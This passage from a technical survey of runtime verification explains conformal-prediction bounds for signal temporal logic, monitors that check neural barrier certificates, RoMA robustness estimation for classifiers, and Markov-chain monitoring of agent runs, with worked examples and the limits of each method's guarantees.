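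The noise must be limited in some way, because unlimited stutter, loss and corruption can together turn any non-empty trace into any other, as Ferguson and colleagues prove. They also point out that an earlier published version of this theorem was false as written.

Two noisy channels can provide more certainty together than either does alone. Suppose two sensors both report that a road user is first approaching, then crossing, then gone. The first channel may have swapped one pair of neighbouring readings, and the second may have corrupted one reading. If the first channel had swapped two of these three readings, the second would have had to corrupt both to give the same report, but it can corrupt only one. The first two readings must therefore be correct. The third is uncertain, because the first channel may have swapped it with a later reading while the second corrupted it.

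This result requires only that each channel stay within its limit, even if the two channels do not fail independently. That helps with neural networks, since two detectors trained on similar images tend to make the same mistakes, but somebody still has to justify the limits. Existing monitors such as R2U2 also cannot evaluate EDMon formulas. Ferguson and colleagues translate the counting case into ordinary LTL and leave a general method to later work.

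### Predicting the rest of the run

Deshmukh and colleagues' limits on the final robustness cover every possible continuation, so they are often too wide to be useful before a run ends. Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, obtain a narrower limit that holds with a chosen probability. Their direct method has five steps:

1. Train a predictor on recorded runs. Lindemann and colleagues use an LSTM, a neural network that processes a sequence one step at a time.
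2. Take a separate set of $K$ recorded runs, the *calibration runs*. Stop each at the same time $t$, let the network predict the rest, and calculate the formula's robustness on the observed beginning plus the predicted rest.
3. Subtract the robustness that the complete run actually had. The difference is the run's *score*, and a positive score means that the prediction was too optimistic.
4. Sort the scores and choose an allowed error rate $\delta$. Let $C$ be the score in position $\lceil (K+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$, counting from the smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up.
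5. In a new run, predict the robustness at time $t$ and subtract $C$. If the result is positive, report that the run is expected to satisfy the formula.

With 99 calibration runs and an allowed error of 5%, the position is $100 \times 0.95 = 95$, so $C$ is the 95th smallest score.

If the new run and the 99 calibration runs come from the same source, the new run's unknown score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are ranked. It exceeds the 95th smallest calibration score only if it takes one of the top five places, which has a probability of at most 5%. This argument holds however bad the predictor is, although a bad predictor makes $C$ large and the limit useless.

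Suppose a car must stay at least 2 metres from an obstacle for the next five seconds, and the 95th smallest score is 1.1 metres. In one run, the predicted smallest distance is 3.5 metres. The predicted robustness is 1.5, and subtracting 1.1 leaves a lower limit of 0.4, so the monitor approves the run. In another run, the predicted smallest distance is 2.8 metres, and the limit is $0.8 - 1.1 = -0.3$. The monitor withholds approval because the prediction satisfies the rule by too little to rule out a violation at the chosen confidence.

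Lower error rates require more calibration runs. A 5% error rate requires at least 19, because with fewer the position in step 4 lies beyond the last score and $C$ becomes infinite. A 0.1% error rate requires at least 999.

Lindemann and colleagues also describe an indirect method, which puts a bound around each predicted state and calculates the lowest robustness possible within those bounds. This shows which part of the formula is at risk. It is also more conservative, because it divides the allowed error among the predicted steps. If the allowed error is 5% over 200 steps, each step gets 0.025%, which requires at least 3,999 calibration runs. In both methods, the same predictor works for any formula over the same signals, but the engineer has to recalculate the bounds when the formula changes.

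### What the 95% covers

At most 5% of all new runs have a limit that is too high, but the share of errors among approved runs can be greater. If the monitor approves 90% of runs, at most 5.6% of those violate the formula, but if it approves only 10%, up to half of them could. The theorem's 95% probability is an average over all runs. It is easy to misread as applying to approved runs alone, because the theorem gives it as the probability of satisfaction "if" the predicted robustness exceeds $C$.

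That average is also taken over the choice of calibration runs. An unlucky set of 99 can give a value of $C$ that is too small, and that value is then used for every later run. The standard deviation of the true coverage across calibration sets is about 2 percentage points with 99 runs and about 0.3 points with 5,680.

Third, the guarantee applies only to one prediction, made at a time fixed in advance. If a monitor repeats the prediction at every step, each step has 95% coverage, but the chance of at least one wrong limit grows over the run. An engineer can avoid this by taking the largest score across all steps of each calibration run and using the 95th smallest of these maximums. The resulting $C$ covers whole runs but gives a lower limit at most steps.

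Lindemann and colleagues tested the direct method on a simulated F-16 fighter aircraft, which had to stay above 750 metres for the next two seconds. They used 5,680 calibration runs and an allowed error of 5%, and the limit held in 96 of 100 test runs. They also report that, in all 100 runs, the formula was satisfied if the limit was positive. Runs without a positive limit count as successes in that figure, so it does not show how often the monitor could approve a run.

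In a driving simulator, two neural controllers steered a car through a long left turn. The rule limited how far the car could stray from the centre of its lane after the first ten seconds. With 200 calibration runs per controller, the limit held in 95 of 100 test runs for each. The indirect method would have been of little use here, since 200 runs support only ten predicted steps at a 5% error rate.

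### When new runs differ from the calibration runs

Lindemann and colleagues assume that all runs are independent and come from the same distribution. The rank argument needs only a slightly weaker condition, *exchangeability*, which means that shuffling the calibration runs and the new run would not change the probability of any outcome. Ninety-nine clips from a single drive do not meet this condition for a drive on another day, because the clips share the same weather, road and traffic.

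A change in conditions also breaks exchangeability. If engineers calibrate on dry roads and the car then drives on snow, the new score will tend to be high, and its chance of landing in the top five places may be far above 5%.

The loss of coverage is limited if the change is small. The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. If this distance between calibration runs and new runs is at most 0.03, coverage falls from 95% to no less than 92%. The engineer can compensate by aiming for 98%, which with 99 calibration runs means taking the 98th smallest score instead of the 95th. The 0.03 is hard to justify because the distance concerns complete runs, and nobody can measure it from a few drives. For a large change, such as from dry roads to snow, the distance may be close to 1, and only new calibration runs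 will help.

The monitor itself can also cause the change. Suppose engineers record the calibration runs without the monitor and then connect it to the brakes. The car now slows down whenever the limit is negative, so the rest of the run no longer resembles the recordings. Only limits calculated before the first intervention still describe what would have happened without any intervention.

Recording new runs with the monitor connected does not fully solve this, because the new recordings give a new value of $C$. That value alters the timing of the monitor's interventions, which changes the runs again. Engineers can avoid this by first fixing the rule for intervening, then recording calibration runs with that rule in force, and using the resulting $C$ only to report a verdict.

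### Checking a certificate during the run

The monitor for neural controllers that Henzinger and colleagues published in 2025 gives a guarantee without probabilities, in exchange for a model of how the system moves. It checks a *certificate*, a function $B$ that assigns a number to every state $x$ and has three properties:

$$\begin{aligned}
B(x) &\ge 0 && \text{at every starting state},\\
B(x) &< 0 && \text{at every unsafe state},\\
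\dot{B}(x) &\ge -\alpha(B(x)) && \text{wherever } B(x) \ge 0.
\end{aligned}$$

Here $\dot{B}$ is the rate at which $B$ changes as the system moves, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. The third condition prevents $B$ from falling on the boundary, where $B$ is zero. A system that starts with $B \ge 0$ therefore never reaches an unsafe state.

Engineers often train a neural network to act as $B$, but training does not ensure that the three properties hold. The monitor checks them only on the set of states that the system could soon reach. It builds this set step by step from the model and known limits on the control commands, without access to the controller. If the set contains no unsafe state, the near future is safe and the monitor has nothing more to check.

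If the set contains an unsafe state, the monitor searches between that state and the current one for a point on the boundary. $B$ is a ReLU network, so it is linear within any region where the same neurons are on, and the conditions there become linear inequalities that are quick to check. The monitor checks the region around the boundary point, then the neighbouring regions where one neuron switches on or off, and continues along the boundary as far as the system could reach. If any check fails, the monitor triggers the fail-safe.

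The soundness proof accounts for calculation time. To guarantee the next $h$ seconds, a monitor that samples every $\varepsilon$ seconds must look $h + 2\varepsilon$ seconds ahead and finish each calculation within $\varepsilon$ seconds. The previous verdict then remains valid until the next one is ready.

Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulated satellite that approaches another satellite in orbit. The state has six dimensions, three for position and three for velocity, and the controller issues a command every 0.1 seconds. The table compares the monitor with SEEV, a tool that tries to verify the certificate for all states in advance. The last two columns show how many of the 323 simulated approaches led to a warning.

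| Layers and neurons per layer | SEEV | Warnings, looking 4 seconds ahead | Warnings, looking 20 seconds ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 8 | Valid, after 50 seconds | 0 | 0 |
| 4 layers of 8 | Valid, after 253 seconds | 0 | 0 |
| 8 layers of 16 | No answer after 2 hours | 5 | 164 |
| 16 layers of 16 | Invalid, after 6 seconds | 5 | 181 |

A failed SEEV check means that the certificate is wrong somewhere in the state space, but not that the satellite is about to enter that part. For the network with eight layers, the monitor showed whether it was. For the largest network, SEEV found the fault in six seconds, so verification in advance was still the better first step.

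The calculation took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, well within the 100 available. But the proof requires every calculation to finish in time, which an average does not establish. Henzinger and colleagues note that the work increases near the boundary, where the monitor has more regions to check. A delay would also be most dangerous there, because when the satellite is that close, the fail-safe may not be able to act in time even after a prompt warning.

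Label errors affect this monitor through the state it observes. If a camera network estimates the satellite's position, the monitor has to compute the reachable states from every position consistent with the estimate. A larger set of starting positions leads to more warnings, and the guarantee fails if the true position is outside that set.

### Sampling around one input

RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment) estimates how easily small random changes to an input would change a classifier's answer. It needs no access to the network's weights or activations. *Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2026) examines whether RoMA could monitor language models that work as classifiers. An earlier version, *Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025), describes the experiments in detail.

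For an input $x_0$, RoMA estimates the share of nearby inputs that get the same label as $x_0$. It generates up to thousands of random variations of $x_0$, runs the classifier on each and records the confidence of the runner-up class. If these confidences follow a normal distribution, or do so after a standard transformation, RoMA fits the distribution and calculates how often the runner-up would become the top class. This lets it estimate a probability even when few or none of the sampled variations change the label.

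On six small networks, Levy and colleagues compared RoMA with Exact Count, an algorithm that calculates the true share. Their results differed by 0.06 to 1 percentage points. RoMA took about eight minutes per network. Exact Count took between four minutes and an hour, and was faster than RoMA on two of the six. On six larger networks, Exact Count had not finished after 24 hours.

*Bounding the Black Box*, a 2026 proposal for certifying AI systems, treats this comparison as confirmation that statistical methods can provide the assurance that mission-critical systems need. <br>

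*Bounding the Black Box* cites an error of up to one percentage point, which is small for networks that fail on at least a tenth of the variations. It is far too large for a system that may fail only once in a million cases, because estimated failure rates of 0% and 1% would both be within that error.

Levy and colleagues then applied RoMA to two versions of BERT, a 110-million-parameter language model, that classified film reviews as positive or negative. They replaced words with similar ones to create up to 1,000 variations of each sentence. The label stayed the same for 97.18% of variations with one version and 96.60% with the other. The confidence scores followed a normal distribution for only 82% and 75% of the sentences, respectively.

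For typing errors, the confidences were not normally distributed even after the transformation, so the statistical argument did not apply. RoMA's estimates of 94.44% and 93.94% were still close to the 94.61% and 93.84% found by testing every possible single-letter error.

RoMA's speed limits its use at runtime. The word-replacement test took up to 36 minutes for 1,821 sentences, or about 1.2 seconds each. That delay might be acceptable for classifying messages, but it is too long for a detector that has 100 milliseconds to process each frame. The typing-error test was slower, taking more than 20 seconds per sentence.

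RoMA estimates how stable a label is under random variations in the input, such as those caused by a scratched lens or a poor connection. It does not check a temporal formula, but its estimate could serve as a signal in one, such as "the label's stability never stays below 90% for three inputs in a row". A stable label can be consistently wrong. Error rates measured on ordinary inputs do not apply to inputs chosen to mislead the monitor.

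### Learning how an agent's runs continue

ProbGuard predicts violations by AI agents from recorded runs, whereas TRAC samples possible continuations from the agent's own model. ProbGuard converts each recorded run into a sequence of symbolic states, such as "the stove is on and the robot has left the kitchen". It then counts how often each state follows another to build a *Markov chain*, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. During a run, it calculates the probability that the agent will stay safe, given its current state, and intervenes if this falls below a threshold.

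Here is a small invented example. While a household robot is cooking, it turns the stove off next in 90% of cases and leaves the kitchen with the stove on in 10%. Once it has left, it returns to the cooking state in 60% of cases, and a fire starts in 40%. Let $u$ be the probability of an eventual fire while the robot is cooking, and $v$ the probability after it has left. Then

$$u = 0.1\,v, \qquad v = 0.4 + 0.6\,u,$$

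which gives $u \approx 0.04$ and $v \approx 0.43$. With a threshold of 90% for staying safe, the monitor does nothing while the robot cooks and intervenes as soon as it leaves the kitchen, before any fire has started.

The guarantee is that, with enough recorded runs, the learned probabilities lie within a chosen distance of the true ones with a chosen confidence. To estimate the probability of a single transition to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, a standard bound requires about 740 visits to the state where it starts. Dangerous states are usually rare, so the recordings contain the fewest visits to them.

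The guarantee also assumes that the symbolic states contain everything relevant to what happens next. If the robot behaves differently when it has left to answer the door than when it has finished cooking, using one state for both cases gives an average that is wrong for each. More detailed states would separate the cases but leave fewer recordings for each state.
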